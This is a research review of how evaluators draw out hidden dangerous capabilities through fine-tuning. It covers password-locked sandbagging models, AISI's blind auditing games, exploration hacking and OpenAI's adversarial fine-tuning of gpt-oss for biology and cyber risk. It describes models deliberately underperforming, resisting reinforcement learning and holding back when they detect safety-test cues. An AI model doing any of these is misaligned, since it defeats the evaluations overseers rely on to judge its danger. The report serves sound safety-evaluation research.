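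Nine bits can be enough because an example may only need to show the model which of its abilities to use. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could correctly reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which reply is wanted, and the model can already do the arithmetic. In experiments on several model families, a companion study, *Bits That Count*, found that bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* used ordinary subjects such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, so it supports the distinction but doesn't show whether fine-tuning would reveal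 or teach any particular weapons skill.

Training on one skill can also change whether a related skill has to be taught or only elicited. After Donoway's team taught models a skill such as multiplication, a related task that had required teaching mainly required eliciting, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Similarly, a developer that adds more biology to its general training could turn a skill that attackers now have to teach into one they only have to elicit.

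Most real cases probably involve both revealing a skill and teaching one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed models as they learned to match medical terms with their catalogue codes. The researchers tentatively suggest that where a model already had a faint association, training strengthened it rather than building one from nothing. They also point out that two fine-tuned models can reach similar accuracy through different mixtures of early memorisation, late learning and forgetting of facts they once had right. Testers therefore need scores from during training as well as from before and after it.

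### Reading the learning curve

Suppose a helpful-only model gets 20% of the held-out tasks right, and 75% after training on five examples. Five examples can't teach a model much, so it almost certainly already had the skill and the original test missed it. The evaluation should use the higher figure, even for a hosted model that no customer can fine-tune, because a user might find a prompt that has the same effect as the training.

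The tester should first check that the model didn't just learn the answer format. A model that gives correct answers in the wrong form can score much higher after a few examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. If formatting explains the jump, the original marking was wrong and the higher score is still the right one, because a malicious user wouldn't mind how the answer was laid out.

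If the same rise from 20% to 75% takes 5,000 examples and comes gradually, the training is probably supplying much of the skill. The higher score then applies to an attacker who has similar data and can fine-tune the model. For a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, 20% may be closer to what users can get. The developer should report how the score rose with the number of examples, because the risk depends partly on how hard it is to collect 5,000 good ones.

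However, slow learning doesn't prove that a skill was absent. Greenblatt's team hid multiple-choice knowledge in a model and then needed a few hundred examples to restore it, possibly because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

A flat start can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a model will never learn. Some tasks depend on many separate pieces of knowledge, and a model can't do them reliably until it has met nearly all of the pieces. If there are 50, and each example covers one at random, the average number of examples before every piece has appeared is:

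50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225

After 50 examples, the model would still have missed about a third of the pieces. A tester who stopped at that point would report that fine-tuning had done little, even though an attacker with a few hundred examples might do much better.

Gains that appear only on tasks resembling the training set are the hardest to interpret. The model may have memorised a pattern, as in tic-tac-toe, or gained a real but narrow skill. It may also be hiding several skills separately, so that training uncovers only the one it touches. Testers can check for memorisation with new tasks that need the same skill but differ in surface details. To tell the other two explanations apart, they also need to train the model on the remaining kinds of task. Until they do, low scores on those tasks are poor evidence that the model can't do them.

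Averages can hide a narrow gain. If training adds 40 points on a type of task that makes up a tenth of the test, the overall score rises by only four. The gain could still matter a great deal if those tasks include the step where most attackers fail. Reporting scores by type of task makes such gains visible.

### Hiding a skill to see whether training finds it

To judge how well fine-tuning reveals hidden skills, researchers need models whose hidden skills are already known. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models in 2024 by training a capable model to imitate the answers of a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the model showed its full ability. The researchers then tried to recover that level of performance by fine-tuning, without using the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code,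 and the researchers used separate problems for hiding the skill, recovering it and measuring the result.

For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on one subject also improved performance on the others, even when each had its own password. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could grade the answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining mistakes.

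Fine-tuning failed or fell short under conditions that could easily arise in a real evaluation. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised performance above that model's own level but often left it far below the ceiling, no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests on Claude 3, which the company had fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Explanations of coding mistakes also stayed below the ceiling when the model couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. When the researchers had hidden a skill in certain subjects, training on a different subject did little to reveal it. Reinforcement learning did poorly at mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reinforce.

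The researchers worried that a skill they had hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover by fine-tuning. They checked this with very small models that had learned to hide the skill from the start of their training. Recovering the skill from these models took two to four times as many examples, but it still worked. This only partly resolves the worry, because a password is a much simpler reason to underperform than any likely to arise on its own, and the main experiments used models that are tiny by current standards.

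Later work has mostly kept the password method but made elicitation harder. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with examples, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning on password-locked models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

### When the tester doesn't know which models are hiding

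AISI's auditing games came closer to a real evaluation because the testers worked blind. One team produced five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team had to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly without training them, and two with training.

The testers were trying to detect sandbagging, which is harder than removing it, so their poor results are weak evidence against fine-tuning. One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a weaker model so well that the testers found nothing suspicious in its answers, but fine-tuning on one demonstration exposed it. The testers ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks where the other sandbagging model, Oak, was hiding its skill. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

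The password, though, improved Oak's hacking score by only 13 points. Training had therefore done more than undo the sandbagging, and some of the extra gain may have been new skill or better use of tools. Harmless models sometimes gained too, by 10 points in two cases, so such gains are weak evidence of deception. They are less of a problem for a tester who only wants to know how well the model can perform, so Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the tested task as a routine precaution.

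The game also qualifies the earlier finding that training a model on one subject reveals skills it hides in others. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and a demonstration from nearly any test raised its scores on the rest. Oak hid only its hacking skill, and training it on other subjects did not reveal that skill. If a requirement let developers fine-tune on a convenient substitute for the hazardous task, testers would miss the hidden skill in a model like Oak.

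Helpful-only training was no substitute either, because training the two sandbagging models not to refuse recovered none of their hidden performance. Earlier studies had reported successes with that method but often used training material much closer to the test. Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and Taylor's team warns that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might resist training more than a password-locked one.

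Testers could instead try to detect sandbagging from the model's internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. Probes were among the more promising tools in the game, but they gave wrong results because of habits built into the harmless models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probe results vary between models and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

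### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Testers can't always use demonstrations. There may be no expert solution to copy for an open-ended research task, and imitating another model's answers can disrupt the way a reasoning model works. That leaves reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successes that the model actually produces. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the model makes *k* attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success is:

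1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model attempts each task 16 times and succeeds 20% of the time, 97% of tasks will give it at least one success to learn from, but if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% will. A model that avoided good answers consistently enough could therefore keep the training from working, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking.

Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B to do this. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, one version tried to give wrong answers, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25%, the level of guessing, to over 50%. Another version always tried to pick the shortest option, and training didn't change its accuracy. It followed its rule less reliably than the first version did, so consistency alone doesn't explain the difference. But picking the shortest option gives the same answer on every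 attempt at a question, and training can't favour one attempt over another if they are all alike.

Other versions underperformed only when there were signs of a safety test. One passed about 65% of coding tests normally, but only about 20% when the code mentioned software that AISI uses for evaluations. Reinforcement learning failed to remove this behavior where the researchers had trained it in thoroughly. Another version had a search tool, modeled on OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, and underperformed by searching for something like "biology studies" when it needed the name of a particular virus. Its accuracy in the test setting fell during training that rewarded accuracy.

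Supervised fine-tuning undid the resistance quickly. Ten training steps raised the biology model's accuracy in the test setting from 80% to 98%. The coding model recovered after about 100 steps of training on a smaller model's solutions, which the researchers had filtered for quality. The 2024 experiments suggest that demonstrations from a weaker model would work less well, and the filtering may explain the difference. Jang's team treats the result as a basic check, because testers facing a real hidden skill may have no such solutions to train on.

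If a model doesn't improve at a task under reinforcement learning, that is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. The evidence is stronger if the same procedure clearly improves a comparable model, or the same model on a similar task, and stronger still if supervised fine-tuning also fails to improve performance.

All of these models resisted because the researchers had trained them to, and another model asked to look for suspicious behaviour could identify them. The researchers also tested leading models without such training. Given enough information about being in training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration, and they did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when they were given it in their instructions. They mostly showed no tendency to act on that reasoning.

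### The case for stopping at a helpful-only model

A developer could reasonably object that task-specific fine-tuning is unnecessary. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the argument that prompting a helpful-only model, with suitable tools, is enough. The same model can be used for many evaluations, whereas task-specific fine-tuning has to be repeated for each skill.

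The argument begins with a list of reasons why a model might underperform, such as a dislike of harmful tasks. If a habit like that shows up across many tasks, ordinary helpful-only training should remove it, provided the training includes some dangerous tasks. Sandbagging could survive if it is so specific to the evaluation that it never appears during this training. The developer then has to argue that such sandbagging is unlikely, perhaps by showing that the model can't work out the strategy, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it doesn't fail easy problems while solving hard ones. Redwood's author judged the models of the time incapable of targeted sandbagging and concluded that prompting would be enough.

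Redwood Research also gives reasons to distrust fine-tuning. People may demonstrate a task in a way that doesn't suit a model. In a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to copy human working habits might make them worse. Fine-tuning can also miss deliberate underperformance when there are few tasks. If ten dangerous tasks were split evenly between training and testing, a model might hold back on just one, and if that one were in the test set, the model would never be trained on it. Training on tasks too similar to the test, on the other hand, can teach a skill the model didn't have. Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a certain date appeared in its prompt, and its success would reveal little about what it could do before training.

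These are good reasons to design the training carefully, but the assumption about sandbagging has weakened. The reasoning that Jang's team observed in leading models is an early form of the ability they must lack for the argument to hold. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 also deliberately underperformed when researchers gave it a reason to. Prompting worked badly in AISI's games too. Cedar gained less from it than some harmless models did, and seemingly irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores as much as sensible ones.

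A more basic reply to the objection, which doesn't depend on sandbagging, is that anyone who has the weights or buys access to a fine-tuning service can get more out of a model than prompting alone would. If a few dozen training examples would give the model a dangerous skill, a test that relies on prompts will miss it. The objection is therefore strongest for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune and whose weights are well protected, and weakest for an open-weight model.

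Fine-tuning doesn't replace tools and scaffolding, whether it reveals a skill or teaches one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how much a model gains from them, so a tester has to run the fine-tuned model with the same tools and scaffolding an attacker would have. Even that test doesn't show how closely the model's score matches what real attackers could achieve.

### What developers of closed models have done

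Anthropic's use of fine-tuning on Claude 3 in 2024 shows that the method is practical for a closed model, but it did not become standard. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee, surveyed the leading companies' public reports and found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions. OpenAI's reports did not make clear whether it was doing so.

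One commenter on the post worked on dangerous-capability testing when it was getting under way in 2022, and warned colleagues then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of them. The colleagues agreed and said they would start with weaker methods and get to fine-tuning eventually. Almost three years later, the commenter was surprised and sad to find that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

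Another commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model at release, because users keep improving the scaffolding afterwards. The survey's author agreed, but replied that companies sometimes use versions specialised for a particular field internally and don't seem to test those either. Testing an existing version would avoid much of the cost of training one for the test.

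What developers do in 2026 is less clear. Jang and colleagues write that leading developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out dangerous capabilities before release, but the work they cite is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. That study doesn't establish what any company does with the closed models that most people use. A developer could clarify this by stating in its system card, for each risk area, whether it fine-tuned the model on the hazardous task, how many examples it used, and the scores before and after.

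## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published one detailed account of fine-tuning a model on hazardous skills before release. Its researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company released in August 2025, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The refusal rate is a poor measure of the harm a model could do, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

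After the training, gpt-oss still scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on most tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field. All the models in the study are now well behind the frontier, so the study is useful mainly as an example of how to run such a test and how strong a conclusion the results can support.

### The attacker and the two steps

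The team simulated an attacker who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but had technical skill, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist training data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the upper end of the assumed budget could pay for a run of that size, but would still need the data, the know-how and the money for failed attempts.

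The team simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few outsiders could match. The study still did not cover everyone who might retrain the model. METR, which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals through additional reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on a general science benchmark. They reported this helpful-only model's scores separately, so readers can see roughly what each later step added.

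In the second step, the team trained one version to be as skilled as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. It didn't train one for AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because it considered the model far from High there and thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

### Four biology tests

OpenAI's earlier models had done much better on biology tests when they could browse the web, so the team trained the biology version to search the web as it reasoned. The team also trained it on specialist biology questions and created extra practice material for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill on which early experiments had shown the model was furthest behind human experts. Assembling some of the training material probably took more expertise than a novice has, so the trained model may be better than any a novice could produce alone.

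The team relied on four main tests. OpenAI developed the first two with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents in national security work.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Far above |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people gain from practice or colleagues | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
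| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert; 54% on a stricter standard | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished procedure that an expert has used | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The expert baselines are rough. OpenAI's paper describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus score. The TroubleshootingBench baseline comes from 12 scientists, so its 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people.

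Even so, the fine-tuned model did better than experts on written questions about creating a threat, and worse than them at working out why an experiment had failed. ProtocolQA carried particular weight in the assessment because, as METR explains, it was the only one of the four biology tests in use before TroubleshootingBench on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. A model that passed all four would have been much harder to place below High.

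### Why removing refusals and adding a browser did most of the work

The released model scored 0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. It rarely refused questions on the other three tests, which look like ordinary laboratory work, so removing refusals could make a large difference only on Gryphon.

An unsigned summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the website Paper Notes lists scores for each stage. On the Gryphon test, removing refusals raised the score from 0 to 62.5%, nearly nine-tenths of the total gain. Training with a browser raised it to 66.9%, and the specialist biology training raised it to 71.5%. On the tacit-knowledge test, removing refusals made almost no difference, browsing added about eight points, and the biology training added less than one. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the whole process added fewer than three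 points.

These figures are second-hand, and the summary's score for o3 on the tacit-knowledge test contradicts the paper's text. But the figures fit the paper's explanation that most of the improvement in biology came from anti-refusal training and the browser.

This is because removing a refusal can reveal a complete answer at once, and a browser supplies facts the model lacks, which helps with questions about obscure knowledge. Browsing helps less with the laboratory tests, because the team blocked websites that might contain the ProtocolQA answers, and the procedures in TroubleshootingBench aren't online.

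Testing a helpful-only model with a browser would thus have revealed most of the danger these tests could detect. This supports the view that developers can often skip further training on the hazardous task, at least for a model like gpt-oss. OpenAI had already given it extensive reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and the researchers expected more of it to bring only targeted improvements. A model with less prior training might gain more from practice on the hazardous task.

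The team also had the model answer each question many times and took its most common answer, but this did not improve its scores on the tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the material from several other biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. The two models did about equally well on biology. The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore get no quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

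That inference is weak. The comparison involves two different models, and halving some datasets is a mild change. The comparison also provides little evidence about documents the filter removed altogether, and the researchers acknowledge that training on them might increase the model's hazardous abilities.

### SecureBio's outside tests

OpenAI also ran four automated tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. The tests covered work with particular pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few experts have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight model R1-0528 when R1-0528 had a browser.

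SecureBio's wider assessment, which included long design tasks, exercises for AI agents, and manual probing by experts, put gpt-oss further behind o3. According to the model card, SecureBio found the fine-tuned model generally better than R1-0528 but below OpenAI's o3 models in reliability and depth. Models with equal averages on short questions can still differ in these ways, which matters to someone who needs help over weeks of work.

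### Cybersecurity: 264 challenges and little change

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text. These challenges were at high-school or college level or had no assigned level. The team used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could browse the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

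The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the confidence intervals, so the training may have had no effect. According to the model card, the fine-tuned version scored three points below o3. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

The team then tested the models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's paper implies that models had some success with hints, but its model card says no model solved any scenario even with them.

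A score of 0% before and after training is also hard to interpret, because it would not change if training helped a model get halfway through an attack instead of a quarter of the way. The result reflects the models of mid-2025, and such findings can go out of date quickly. In AISI's later tests, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better defended network in every attempt.

### Why the two fields differed

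Browsing and the removal of refusals helped most in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early, which had little to do with knowledge of hacking. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred cyber challenges did not fix these habits.

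The training material may also explain why the training did little. It had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The study therefore doesn't show that all cyber training would fail, and a group with a larger and more realistic set of tasks might do better.

The team also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had it propose several possible next actions at each step and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

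Attackers can also just keep trying. The researchers estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, using this formula:

share solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how much each retry adds. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. For a hypothetical model with a 20% chance of success per attempt, reaching 75% would take seven attempts if they were independent and 39 if *α* were 0.5.

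For gpt-oss the estimate was 367 attempts. The researchers got this number by extrapolating a curve fitted to the existing scores, a calculation they call naive. Whether that many attempts is feasible depends on the target. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws could run hundreds of attempts on its own computers, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a live network could not fail that often without a serious risk of discovery.

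### Comparing gpt-oss with o3

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High relies heavily on comparisons with o3, which the company had already placed below High in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the team used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what attackers might get from the hosted model by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. In cybersecurity, it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

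Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges without hints. On nearly all of OpenAI's other tests, o3 scored higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The possible exception is the tacit-knowledge test, where Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead but the model card lists o3 as the best model. A one-point difference either way hardly affects the conclusion.

The classification of o3 matters much more. If o3 was at High, scoring a little below o3 would be poor evidence that gpt-oss is safe. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology by the time gpt-oss came out.

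*Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, a post by an outside critic, gives a 35% chance that o3 would in retrospect count as High and a 25% chance that gpt-oss would. Both figures are one person's guesses. The critic accepts that gpt-oss is not much more useful for biological attacks than other open models, but does not think the tests rule out High.

### Comparing it with other open-weight models

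The team also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by a small margin. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the Gryphon test, all three models were within the margin of error of gpt-oss. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the released version was also ahead.

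The comparison favoured gpt-oss because the team did not fine-tune the other models in the same way or give them the same tools. It did use jailbreaks to get around their refusals on the Gryphon test, and it tested a search product apparently built on R1 to estimate the effect of browsing. The same fine-tuning and tools would probably have raised the other models' scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead. The unequal treatment therefore strengthens OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download, but it does not support the separate claim that gpt-oss was below High.

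The release of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking during the study also helped OpenAI's case, because both models did well enough to reduce the apparent effect of releasing gpt-oss. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so its four tests compared gpt-oss only with o3 and DeepSeek's model.

The 2025 abstract says these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) replaced that statement with one saying the results led them to believe the net new harm from release was limited. The findings about o3 and the open-weight models are the same in both abstracts.

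### What could make the estimates wrong

The researchers list several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. Their scaffolding was basic, and other studies had improved results with scaffolds that let a model track its progress and delegate parts of a task. They thought combining gpt-oss with other models might also help. They relied on reinforcement learning, which may add less factual knowledge than further pre-training.

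The critic's post describes the work as "low/moderate effort elicitation", because OpenAI had not done a substantial research programme on drawing out biology skills. The model card refers to "maximum elicitation conditions". The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI used its best existing methods without developing new ones, but that would not settle whether the resulting score can serve as an upper bound on misuse.

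Other errors could make the model look more dangerous than it is. One commenter on the post argued that gpt-oss had been trained for well-known benchmarks and performed much worse on private ones, and the post's author found this plausible. Another commenter, who had worked in a biology laboratory, said existing tests miss physical skills such as handling samples without contaminating them. The researchers likewise describe most of their tests as harmless substitutes for the real steps in an attack.

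Some of their confidence intervals are also several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The scores don't measure some traits that could matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it invents facts. The researchers still consider the added risk small, but they warn against looking only at marginal risk, since a series of small steps could eventually bring open models to a dangerous level.

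To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private and described its training only in outline, so outsiders can't settle these questions by repeating the work exactly. The precaution is reasonable, but it makes independent review more important.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They received details of the training material and an early draft of the paper with preliminary results for o4-mini, and they could question the researchers at a meeting. OpenAI received their advice before running its experiments on gpt-oss, so the reviewers could still improve the test.

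OpenAI would consider only recommendations from METR that concerned catastrophic risk, related to elicitation or additional tests, and were feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing anything about the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

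METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several improved the study. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated how well models did, and ran all the models again. The extra practice in finding errors in laboratory procedures also met one of METR's requests. Another urgent request was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, so readers could tell refusals from inability. OpenAI responded by reporting results for the version with only its refusals removed.

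Published counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted don't agree. METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The model card says that all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. If METR made 17 of the 22, including six of the urgent ones, the other reviewers made only five recommendations in total but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some recommendations.

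OpenAI explained why it declined the three remaining urgent items. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its threshold decisions because the test is an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. It also declined to apply a stronger scaffold to every evaluation, saying its partial trials suggested little further gain.

The most serious disagreement was over what would count as High. METR considers five of its urgent recommendations implemented, but sees only partial progress on the sixth, which asked for clear criteria and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not reveal the thresholds, the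 reasons for them or how it had registered them.

Without those criteria, a reader can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than experts on ProtocolQA, but can't tell what score would have changed OpenAI's decision. METR suggests developers could share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation, and update them regularly as new tests appear.

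## Whether a fine-tuned score is an upper bound on misuse

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the idea that no relevant attacker could make the model much more dangerous than its own researchers had. Some object that the fine-tuned model's score overstates the risk, because ordinary attackers can't do what OpenAI can, and others that it understates the risk, because a government could do more. Both objections can be right, since they concern different attackers.

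### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that a fine-tuned score caps the danger has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The testers got at least as high a score out of the model as any relevant attacker could.
2. The test tasks stand for the real harm, so an attacker whose version of the model scores low can't do much damage with it.
3. The testers' score therefore caps the harm that relevant attackers could do with the model.

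The first premise compares two maximums. Let *s(m)* be the model's score under method *m*, where a method covers everything done to raise the score, including training, tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Let *T* be the methods the testers tried and *A* the methods open to a particular attacker. Then:

measured score = max of *s(m)* over all *m* in *T*

attacker's reach = max of *s(m)* over all *m* in *A*

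The measured score is at least as high as the score an attacker could reach only if, for every method in *A*, some method in *T* does at least as well. Testers don't have to copy every possible attack if one of their methods beats all of the attacker's. But however many methods they try, the measured score will be too low if the attacker has a better one. Testers can't run a method they haven't thought of, so they always need some further argument that the attacker has no better method.

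The second premise connects scores to harm. Let *g(x)* be the most harm an attacker could do with a version of the model that scores *x*, and suppose that *g* never falls as the score rises. Then:

actual harm ≤ *g*(attacker's reach) ≤ *g*(measured score)

The first inequality depends on whether the tasks represent the harm, and the second on whether the testers tried hard enough. A developer could meet one condition but not the other, for example by getting the highest possible score on a test that leaves out the step where AI would help an attacker most.

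A hypothetical model shows how the same score can be too high for one attacker and too low for another:

| Method | Score | Testers | Novice | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past refusals with prompts | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing refusals and adding a web browser | 45% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on examples written by specialists | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A much larger training run, with custom software | 75% | No | No | Yes |
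| **Best score within reach** | | **60%** | **45%** | **75%** |

The testers report 60%, which is 15 points higher than the novice could reach and 15 points lower than the state could. If the developer's warning level were 50%, the result would trigger a warning about novices who couldn't reach that level. The model would pass if the level were 70%, even though a state could exceed it.

### Redwood Research's analysis

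Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, meaning a number that a model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. The developer first chooses the measure, such as how many backdoors (hidden ways in) a model inserts into the company's code each month. It then builds a substitute task that it can test safely, tries to get the model to perform as well as possible on it, and extrapolates from the result to the original measure. The first premise of the upper-bound argument concerns the developer's efforts on the substitute task, and the second concerns the choice of task and the extrapolation.

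Elicitation can set an upper bound on what people could achieve by modifying the model or working with it. It can also set one on what the model might do by itself if something in real use brought out behaviour that it hadn't shown in testing. In both cases, the developer replaces the person or model it doesn't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which Redwood Research calls a "bounding adversary".

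When the threat is a person, the developer has to show that its testers put in more labour and have more skill than the attackers they represent. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, and they can read any new research that the terrorists can.

This comparison is valid only while the deployment stays the same. The machine-learning research community keeps finding better ways to train and use models, and no company can hire a team to match it. A developer can forecast those improvements or repeat its tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests is enough if the model stays on secure company computers, because the developer can respond when the scores become worrying. Once the weights are public, later tests can still reveal a danger, but the developer can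 no longer withdraw the model.

The threat from the model itself is harder to bound. For this threat, Redwood Research compares prompting a helpful-only model with task-specific fine-tuning, which it calls capability-specific fine-tuning. Both methods rely on what a model learns in training carrying over to the test, but it has to carry over in a different way for each.

Prompting a helpful-only model relies on the effects of its helpful-only training carrying over to dangerous tasks that weren't part of it. This is least plausible if the model holds back on only a few of those tasks. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task depends less on the model's general behaviour, but a model that would hold back on the test must also hold back on the training tasks, or the training has nothing to correct. The training must also penalise the poor performance, and the correction must last during the test.

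Any of these steps can fail. If a model is better than its human graders at some skill, they may be unable to tell its best work from a deliberately mediocre answer. A model might also detect that it didn't write the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Some abilities, such as learning over a month-long task, might develop from shorter tasks in a way that developers can't train directly.

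Developers can make the first assumption safer by training on tasks very similar to the test, but this makes them more likely to teach the model a skill instead of revealing one. Someone who can fine-tune the model could teach it the same skill, so a taught skill should count in an estimate of what that person could do with the model, but not in an estimate of what the model might do by itself without fine-tuning.

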